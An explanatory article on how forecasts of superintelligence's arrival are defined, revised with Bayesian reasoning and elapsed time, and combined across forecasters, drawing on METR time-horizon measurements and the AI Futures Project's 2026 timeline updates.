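# How forecasts of superintelligence's arrival are revised and combined

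## What a forecast of superintelligence says

Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. None exists as of December 2026. For decades people have forecast when human-level and superhuman machines will arrive, and the older forecasts often gave a single year. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, includes both forecasts in a short history. Most forecasters now attach a probability to a date, as Legg did.

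As evidence about AI comes in, a forecaster has to revise the probabilities for when superintelligence will arrive. Anyone who consults several forecasters also has to combine their answers into an estimate short enough to publish. In 2026, Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale catastrophes, gave a combined estimate of 2028 to 2050, with a median of medians of 2031. To understand that estimate, a reader needs some terms defined, starting with superintelligence.

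### The milestones

Forecasters usually expect AI to take over the work of building AI before superintelligence arrives, so they also estimate dates for several earlier milestones. The definitions below come from the AI Futures Project, and other writers have adopted them.

The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project counts an AI as an AC if a present-day company with no human coders, giving the AI 5% of its computing power, would move as fast as it would with human coders and no AI.

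The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The test is of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Using 1% of the company's computing power, a SAR must match a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. It must also pass the test for an AC.

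Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. It could fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to automate them all at once, since there may be too few chips to run enough copies, but it must be able to automate any 10% of them at once using half of the country's AI computing power.

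For superintelligence, the project keeps the 95% of remote jobs but raises the standard. The AI must exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median professional. To measure its lead, the project ranks the AI within an imagined, unlimited population of trained people and converts its rank into standard deviations. If the best human in some job is 3 standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is 6 above that, at 9. The definition makes clear what the forecaster means, but it is of little help in recognizing when superintelligence has arrived. On a normal curve, only about one person in nine billion billion reaches 9 standard deviations, so nobody could confirm the milestone by comparing the system with actual people.

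### Why a date for one milestone is no date for another

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must also be an automated coder, and a superintelligence can do whatever a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) can. The harder milestone in each pair therefore can't be more likely to arrive by a given date than the easier one. The gap between their probabilities depends on takeoff, the period from automated coding or research to superintelligence, which needs its own forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave forecasts for two milestones short of superintelligence. They all judged that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

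Readers can easily mistake forecasts of other events for forecasts of superintelligence because writers use the word loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027 but applies the word to anything from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) upwards. Mowshowitz also lists timelines that end in a different kind of event, such as the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Even careful records mix these events. The AI Futures Project's history of its founder Daniel Kokotajlo's median AGI forecasts lists 2030 for November 2020, but the remark behind that date was about the point of no return.

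Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest label. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, disputed the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met this definition. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term. Where it still plots "AGI" in charts of its past forecasts, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means TED-AI.

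For someone who expects a milestone within a few years, Planned Obsolescence estimates that changing its definition can easily double or triple the median time to reach it. The newsletter distinguishes three stages in the automation of AI research. Adequacy is reached once AIs could make any progress at all on their own, parity once losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the humans, and supremacy once research would go faster without the humans. It guesses that parity would come a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy up to a year after parity. Two people who agree completely about the future could therefore give dates three years apart for "automated AI research" if they define it differently.

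The definition of a term can also change while the term stays the same. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, published with its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, required a SAR to be faster than the best human researcher and cheap enough to run in many copies. The current definition drops the thirtyfold speed and thirtyfold numbers and requires a SAR only to match the best researchers. SAR forecasts made in early 2025 and late 2026 therefore refer to different events.

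Sentinel's definition, a system "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", is looser than the project's because it puts no number on "much", and stricter because "every", read literally, means that falling short on a single task would delay the date. When a reader suggested a more concrete definition, like the project's, Sentinel replied that the point wasn't worth much effort for a periodical. The reader answered that their own median could be anywhere from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition. A loose definition is reasonable for a newsletter tracking its own number from one issue to the next, but much less so for anyone comparing that number with another group's.

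### The arrival curve

A full forecast is an arrival curve, which gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date. Statisticians call this a cumulative distribution. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall.

An invented forecaster gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2035 and an 80% chance of ever arriving. The other rows of the table give the forecaster's probabilities for dates between and beyond those.

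| By the end of | Chance that it has arrived | Percentage points added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5 (all years to 2027) |
| 2028 | 10% | 5 |
| 2029 | 18% | 8 |
| 2030 | 27% | 9 |
| 2031 | 34% | 7 |
| 2032 | 39% | 5 |
| 2033 | 43% | 4 |
| 2034 | 47% | 4 |
| 2035 | 50% | 3 |
| 2045 | 65% | 15 (over 10 years) |
| 2060 | 74% | 9 (over 15 years) |
| 2100 | 80% | 6 (over 40 years) |
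| Ever | 80% | 0 |

A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a stated probability. This forecaster's 10th percentile is the end of 2028. The 50th percentile, or median, is the end of 2035, by which time arrival is as likely as not. There is no 90th percentile because the curve levels off at 80%, and the remaining 20% is the probability that superintelligence never arrives.

Published forecasts usually give only two or three points of the curve. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus on average gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, with AGI defined by four conditions. Those two points don't show whether the remaining 50% of the probability is concentrated in the 2030s or extends into the next century.

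### Median, mode and mean

The mode is the most likely year. In the table it is 2030, which adds nine percentage points, more than any other year, and is five years before the median. The invented forecaster still thinks the odds are about ten to one against arrival in 2030.

The mode comes first because the curve is right-skewed. It starts at the present day and has a right tail that extends for decades. Uncertainty about the pace of progress is enough to produce this shape. If the remaining work would take six years at the expected pace, doubling the pace saves three years, while halving it adds six. The AI Futures Project gave another cause in reply to a reader's question. It expects computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so a forecaster who moves to later dates has to spread the uncertainty over more years.

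Real curves have the same lean. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

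Kokotajlo's 10th percentile lies 10 months before the median and the 90th lies 29 months after it. For Lifland the distances are about two and a half years and nearly 41 years. The three forecasters hardly differ on the earliest plausible date. Most of their disagreement is in the right tail, where a headline median doesn't reach. (All three shortened their forecasts again in November.)

Confusing mode and median has already made one group's change of mind look bigger than it was. *AI 2027* was named after its authors' modal year, at a time when Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* names several newspapers that later compared the old mode with a newer median-type figure.

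The mean, the average of all possible dates weighted by probability, is of little use here. It has no finite value if the forecast gives any probability to "never." Without the "never" cases, the invented forecaster's mean is about 2039 and the median is 2033, but the mean still depends on distant dates that nobody can estimate with any confidence. If the six percentage points between 2061 and 2100 were instead spread over the two centuries after 2100, the mean would rise to about 2048 and the median would not change.

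A computer model with many uncertain inputs can produce another date that resembles a median. Running the model once with every input at its median value gives a single date. Running it many times with inputs drawn at random gives a probability curve over dates, whose median can be quite different. The forecaster then usually adjusts the curve for whatever the model leaves out, and the result is the all-things-considered forecast. This adjustment can move the date earlier or later. In January 2026, Lifland's own median for AC was about a year and a half later than the model's. For TED-AI it was about a year and a half earlier, because Lifland thought the model's takeoff was too slow.

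### The conditions attached

Most of these dates are also conditional. Sentinel's estimate assumes that neither governments nor the companies slow development, and that no catastrophe intervenes. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates assumed no slowdown. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters were leaving these out. It then decided to forecast what happens if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", because it considered this more informative than guessing how much development might slow.

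A forecast that assumes nobody slows development is earlier than a forecast of what will actually happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance by 2030 is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%, so the median for the actual world is later than the conditional median of 2030.

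### Who revises and who combines

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts publicly, and in April 2026 it announced a tentative plan to publish new dates every quarter. Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in 2024 (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*).

The other groups mostly combine forecasts. Sentinel pools the judgements of its own small team in a newsletter about possible catastrophes. It drew its foresight team from the top people at Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong track records, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be. AI Impacts runs large surveys of researchers who publish in machine learning. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the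 public. That panel has begun to revise its forecasts as well as combine them. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, in which panelists again answered a question about AI's effect on society that they had first answered in the summer of 2025.

Sentinel's "median of medians" is the middle value of the forecasters' individual median dates.

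## What a revision must do with new evidence and with elapsed time

Before anyone can usefully combine forecasts, each forecaster has to keep their own arrival curve up to date. A few rules of probability cover how to revise the curve as measurements of AI progress come in and as time passes without superintelligence. The examples below follow an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2026, gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance of never arriving.

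### Weighing a year of data

A forecaster tracks a measure of AI capability that grows exponentially, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete, but is unsure of its doubling time. The forecaster thinks 4 months and 7 months are equally likely. A 4-month doubling time implies 3 doublings over a year, and a 7-month one implies about 1.7. The year's data then show 2.8 doublings.

Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. If measurement errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, the result is 0.33 standard deviations from the 4-month prediction and 1.81 from the 7-month one. The height of a normal curve *z* standard deviations from its center is proportional to exp(−*z*²/2), which is 0.946 for the 4-month hypothesis and 0.195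 for the 7-month one. The ratio is about 4.9, so even odds become 4.9 to 1, and the probability of the 4-month hypothesis rises from 50% to 83%.

If the noise is doubled to 1.2 doublings, the same result raises the probability only to 60%, while halving the noise to 0.3 raises it above 99%. The effect is this large because the formula uses the square of the noise. The noise term should include errors in the test itself and also any mismatch between what the test measures and the abilities that matter for superintelligence. If the measure is only a loose guide to those abilities, even a precise reading of it is weak evidence.

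To revise the forecast, the forecaster needs the chance of arrival under each hypothesis. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if the doubling time is 4 months and a 10% chance if it is 7 months. Before the data, the average chance was 30%. Afterwards it is 0.83 × 50% + 0.17 × 10%, or about 43%. With the larger noise term, it would be only 34%.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster who does this would revise a forecast too much after one new model's benchmark score and too little after several years of consistent growth.

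### When the date passes and nothing has arrived

Now suppose the forecaster ignores all measurements and learns only that 2030 has ended without superintelligence. The 30% assigned to the years up to 2030 drops to zero. The remaining probabilities total 70%, so the forecaster divides each by 0.7 to make them sum to 100%.

| | Forecast at the end of 2026 | After 2030 ends without arrival |
|---|---|---|
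| By the end of 2030 | 30% | 0% |
| By the end of 2035 | 50% | 29% |
| By the end of 2045 | 65% | 50% |
| By the end of 2060 | 74% | 63% |
| Never | 20% | 29% |

The new median is the old 65th percentile, since half of the remaining 70 percentage points lie between the 30th and 65th percentiles. In four years, the median has moved ten years later, from 2035 to 2045. The forecaster had given a 70% chance that superintelligence would not have arrived by now, so they made no mistake. Doctors use the same arithmetic for patients who have already survived for some time. *Conditional Survival* (2026), a statistics tutorial, divides the chance of surviving five years by the chance of surviving two to get the chance that someone who has survived two years will reach five.

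Shumsky (1998), in *Optimal Updating of Forecasts for the Timing of Future Events*, proposed forecasting the average departure time for a flight known to be still on the ground. In his example, the first forecast is 28 minutes. If the plane is still there at 30 minutes, the forecast becomes 39, and at 40 minutes it becomes 48. Adding the elapsed time to the old date might seem simpler, and the American air traffic system once did roughly that. If a flight hadn't left by its forecast time, the system added five minutes, and kept adding five until the plane took off or an hour had passed. Shumsky objected that this ignores how departure times are distributed.

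A forecaster can make the adjustment before 2030. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* (2022) calculates it from the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next short interval given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant, the 30% chance of arrival by 2030 falls to 23% after a year without arrival, 16% after two and 9% after three. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance falls to 28%, 23% and 14%. The post's example of a rising rate is India's nuclear arsenal, which has to reach 161 warheads before it can reach 200. Someone who expects automated coding to come well before superintelligence should reason similarly, because the absence of superintelligence in 2027 would be almost no evidence about 2030.

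Real forecasters also see how much progress AI made during those years, and fast progress can easily outweigh the effect of elapsed time. A model fitted to today's data and started from today already accounts for non-arrival, so dividing its output by 0.7 would count non-arrival twice. If a forecast assumed that nobody would slow development, but governments did slow it in 2028, the absence of superintelligence in 2030 is much weaker evidence against the original forecast.

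### No predictable drift

Today's probability of arrival by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities that the forecaster might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named this rule in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It follows from splitting a probability into cases:

P(arrival) = P(arrival | high) × P(high) + P(arrival | low) × P(low)

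Here "high" means that the year's growth is above 2.36 doublings, halfway between the two predictions, and "low" means that it is below. Before the data arrive, each has a 50% chance. If the forecaster learns only whether growth was high or low, the chance of arrival by 2030 becomes 44% after a high result and 16% after a low one, and the average is the 30% they began with. A forecaster who expected to give a 44% chance after either result should already give that chance before the data arrive.

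A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by probability. The direction of the next revision can still be quite predictable, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Carlsmith imagined someone who was 80% sure that GPT-6, then still in the future, would be "scary smart". That person would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their current estimate is 42%. The estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 points and a 20% chance of falling by 32, so the expected change is zero.

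Elapsed time follows the rule too. If the forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and assumes a constant hazard rate, the chance that it arrives during 2027 is 8.5%. The forecaster's probability would rise to 100% if it arrived that year and fall to 23.5% if it didn't, and the weighted average is still 30%. But anyone still forecasting in 2028 does so because superintelligence hasn't arrived, so a gradual fall in their probability of arrival by 2030 is normal.

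Carlsmith also infers that nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-*x* chance that their probability will later be *x* times as high. A forecaster who gives 10% to arrival by 2030 can't also think it 25% likely that they will one day say 50%, because that possibility alone would contribute 12.5 points to the average. Sceptics can check their forecasts against this limit by asking how much a very impressive new model would change them, and how likely such a model is.

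### What a run of revisions can prove

Suppose a forecaster has raised the probability of arrival by 2030 six times in a row. If rises and falls were equally likely each time, six moves in the same direction would happen about 3% of the time. If each revision had an 80% chance of being a small rise, as in Carlsmith's example, six rises in a row would happen 26% of the time. So the size of the revisions matters as well as their number. Six rises of one point each are easy to explain, but rises of ten points each suggest that the forecaster is taking in news too slowly.

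Economic forecasters have often revised their forecasts in the same direction several times in a row. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. If forecasters used all their information as soon as they got it, their successive revisions would be uncorrelated, but the correlation was positive in 50 of 51 tests.

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) showed that perfect Bayesians can produce the same pattern of errors, so the pattern doesn't prove that the forecasters were irrational. The paper's simulated forecasters applied Bayes' rule to American interest rates without knowing what process generated them. In 1951 they gave little weight to large, lasting changes in rates, which was sensible after a long history of stability under the gold standard. Rates then rose for decades and fell for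 decades. Because the simulated forecasters learned slowly from a reasonable but unlucky starting point, their forecasts were biased and their errors correlated, much like those of real professionals.

In the doubling-time example, suppose the true doubling time is 4 months but the forecaster initially gives that only a 5% chance. If each year's data show exactly 3 doublings, with the original noise of 0.6, Bayes' rule raises the 5% to 34%, then 84%, then 98%. All three revisions go in the same direction, and all three are correct. They are consistent with the no-drift rule because it applies to the average over every world the forecaster considers possible, and the forecaster observes only one of those worlds.

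A single series of revisions can't show whether a forecaster is updating correctly. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) tests whether revisions average zero and are uncorrelated, but such a test needs a collection of forecasts, and the arrival of superintelligence is one event. So a run of revisions in the same direction is a good reason to ask the forecaster which piece of news justified each step. If the forecaster keeps citing things they had expected all along, they should have revised earlier.

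Forecasters can also change their minds too much in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measured movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. For a Bayesian who starts at probability *p* and eventually learns the answer, the expected total is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.21 at 30%. A swing from 20% to 50% and back adds 0.18 to the total. In forecasts by more than three thousand people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified. One person's total can exceed its expected value by luck, so this test is also much better for judging a crowd than an individual.

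Forecasters should still not revise slowly for the sake of appearances. Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and more than doubled the figure soon afterwards. Under the earlier estimate, the chance of such a large increase should have been less than 50%. Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better number at once. Spreading the correction over several revisions would add the kind of drift that the rule forbids.

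### Why median dates may drift

The no-drift rule applies to the probability of arrival by a fixed date. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (2021) uses it to check how the probability of passing a fixed threshold changes over time. The rule need not hold for a median date, because a median is not an average.

Someone who gives a 60% chance to arrival in 2030 and 40% to 2050, and who will learn next year which is right, has a median of 2030 today. Next year their median will be either 2030 or 2050, with a probability-weighted average of 2038, so they can correctly expect it to move eight years later on average. If the two chances were swapped, the median would be 2050 today and its expected value next year would be 2042, so they could expect it to move earlier.

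A mean arrival date would satisfy the rule, but it exists only for forecasters who give no probability to superintelligence never arriving. Anyone checking a forecaster for drift should therefore ask each time for the probability of arrival by the same date, such as the end of 2035.

### Counting each piece of evidence once

In the doubling-time example, one year of data raised the probability of the 4-month hypothesis from 50% to 83%. Counting the same data twice would raise it to 96%. A forecaster can easily do this by accident when the same evidence reaches them again through another person.

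Suppose a colleague also started at even odds, read the same data, and then learned something else that doubled their odds. The colleague is now at 9.7 to 1, or 91%. The forecaster, at 4.9 to 1, should apply only the colleague's extra factor of two, which also brings them to 91%. If the forecaster treated the colleague's 91% as new evidence, they would multiply 4.9 by 9.7 and end up at 98%.

The correction is simple only because the example gives the colleague's reasons. A bare 91% doesn't show how much of it came from the shared data, a difficulty that *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) finds in forecasts generally. Knowing that two people used the same source doesn't determine the size of the discount either, since, as *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) proves, a common origin is compatible with any pattern of correlation between them. It is more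 useful to ask the colleague what they believed before the report came out and what else has changed their mind since.

In November 2026, many forecasters shortened their timelines after a report from METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but thought they should have made many of these changes months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. A forecaster who had believed the companies should have revised less, since METR's report mostly confirmed what they had said. Someone who revised after reading the report, and again each time a well-known forecaster announced a new date because of it, would have counted the same evidence several times.

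A forecaster's own indicators can overlap in the same way. Two benchmarks run on the same few models will both produce high scores if those models happen to be unusually strong, so the second score adds less evidence than it would if it came from different models.

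## Revising the date from the length of tasks AI can do

Real forecasters, like the invented one in the doubling-time example, track the length of the tasks that AI can complete. When the AI Futures Project revised its dates in April 2026, it still considered task length the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. METR publishes the measurements as time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

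### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it generally uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that METR used estimates for 29% of the tasks.

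The AI then attempts every task several times. It usually succeeds at short tasks and fails at long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for *t* gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

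When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Those two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. Under the resulting curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. The curve also implies a 99% horizon of half a minute, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks.

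The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and an AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. The 50% success rate at that horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, as a new hire would, so an employee who knew the project would probably finish sooner.

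### The measurements in 2026

METR released version 1.1 of its measurements in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the set grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, which made little difference to the results. The new tasks changed the estimated trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
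|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the oldest models) |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times since 2023 shortened partly because METR re-measured existing models. Its estimates of the task length that two versions of GPT-4 could handle fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. A forecaster who shortens a doubling time for this reason is correcting an old measurement rather than responding to new progress in AI.

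The next few models were close to the limit of what the new tasks could measure. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to about a fifth. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR then added much longer tasks. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

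A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of version 1.1, had already estimated about tenfold annual growth, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable part of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no slowdown so far.

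### Turning a horizon into a date

To get a date from these numbers, a forecaster chooses the horizon that the milestone requires and counts the doublings needed to reach it:

months to milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend in this way to a skilled worker's day, week, month and year, and counts a work-year as 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months each, these would take 22 months from November 2026, so the trend would reach a work-year in autumn 2028.

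Requiring 80% success makes the date later. If the best model's 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's was, the 80% horizon is now about 5 hours. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 31 months, which moves the date to the middle of 2029.

An error in the present horizon moves the date only a little. If the true figure is half the published one, the date is later by one doubling time, here 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time can move the date more, because it affects every remaining doubling. If the doubling time is 5.5 months instead of 3.6, the 22 months become 34.

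This is fortunate, because the horizons are quite uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Most of that difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks. Choosing another reasonable curve could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and double the 80% horizons.

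The doubling time seems more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. In the 22-month example, a 10% change in the doubling time would move the date by about two months, and a 2.3-fold change in the horizons would move it by about four. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one bias that would affect the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would appear shorter than they should.

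### The revision of April 2026

The AI Futures Project used METR's measurements to estimate when the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive. In April 2026 it changed two of the main inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut it from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an AC from three work-years to one.

| | AC median before | AC median in April 2026 |
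|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 |

Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) also moved about a year and a half earlier. (Both forecasters have shortened their AC dates since.)

The project gave three reasons for the faster doubling. Version 1.1 had a steeper trend, the newest models (Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) had kept up the fast pace seen since 2024, and the forecasters had re-examined the older data. Only the newest models provided new evidence about AI, since the other two reasons corrected how the forecasters had read evidence they already had.

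Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The model's measured horizon also supported the faster doubling time, so it influenced both inputs. The inputs are distinct, since one is how fast horizons grow and the other is how long they must become. But if both changes came from the same surprise at one strong model, the revision counted some of the evidence twice.

The project also mentioned evidence from outside METR's tests. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than the project did. The project gave their opinions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then. By the no-drift rule, learning that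 some did expect one must raise the probability that it arrives by then.

A simplified calculation shows how much each of Kokotajlo's changes contributed. Suppose the present 80% horizon is one hour and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching three work-years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.55 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to 2,000 hours removes 1.6 doublings and reduces the wait to 44 months. The faster doubling therefore shortens the wait by 19 months, and the lower requirement shortens it by another 6.

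How much of the time saved comes from each change depends slightly on which is counted first. If the requirement is lowered first, while doublings still take 5.5 months, that saves nearly 9 months and the faster doubling saves 16. For Lifland, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5 would shorten the wait by 18%, whatever the requirement.

### Why the full model moved by a different amount

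The simplified calculation moves the date 25 months earlier, but Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half. Lifland and colleagues explain that in the full model, the required horizon affects the date indirectly, by setting how much effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) an AC needs. The date then depends on how quickly effective compute grows, which AI itself speeds up by helping with the research. The published median is also an all-things-considered forecast, not the model's raw output.

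The model can also make each doubling of the horizon easier or harder than the one before. Suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so that a first doubling of 4 months is followed by one of 3.6 and one of 3.24. From the same one-hour start, the waits become:

| First doubling and required horizon | Every doubling takes equally long | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
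| 5.5 months, three work-years | 69 months | 40 months |
| 4 months, three work-years | 50 months | 29 months |
| 4 months, one work-year | 44 months | 27 months |

If each doubling is faster than the one before, the two changes together move the date 13 months earlier instead of 25. Lowering the requirement moves it less than 2 months earlier instead of 6, because it removes the last doublings, which are the quickest.

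### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. If the doublings keep getting shorter, growth is superexponential (faster than exponential), and the horizon can become infinite in a finite time. In the example with a first doubling of 4 months, all the doublings together take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. The forecast date is therefore never more than 40 months away, however long the required task is.

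In 2025 the blogger titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, objected that this kind of growth could dominate the forecast in the timelines model published with *AI 2027*. In the example, learning that the present horizon is one minute instead of one hour would barely change the date. It would delay reaching one work-year by only 6 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, compared with 24 months at a constant 4 months per doubling.

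The forecast date depends heavily on how much the doublings speed up. If the doubling time stays constant, AI would reach tasks of one work-year in 44 months. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, that would take 34 months, and if each takes 15% less, 22 months. Measurements can't easily distinguish these cases. After four doublings, which take 16 months at the constant rate, the 5% path is only about one month ahead. An error of a factor of two in one model's horizon equals four months of progress at the constant rate, which could easily hide that difference.

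There is a good argument for expecting some acceleration. Someone who can run a six-month project well can probably run a year-long one, so longer tasks may at some point require few new skills. An AI that matched skilled people at tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon, which it could never reach at a constant doubling time. This argument doesn't establish when the acceleration should begin, and it might begin only at horizons far longer than today's.

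METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025. An exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Most of the recent fast growth came after that period, and the doubling times in version 1.1 are shorter for later starting years. This could reflect continuous acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that doubling times are still getting shorter.

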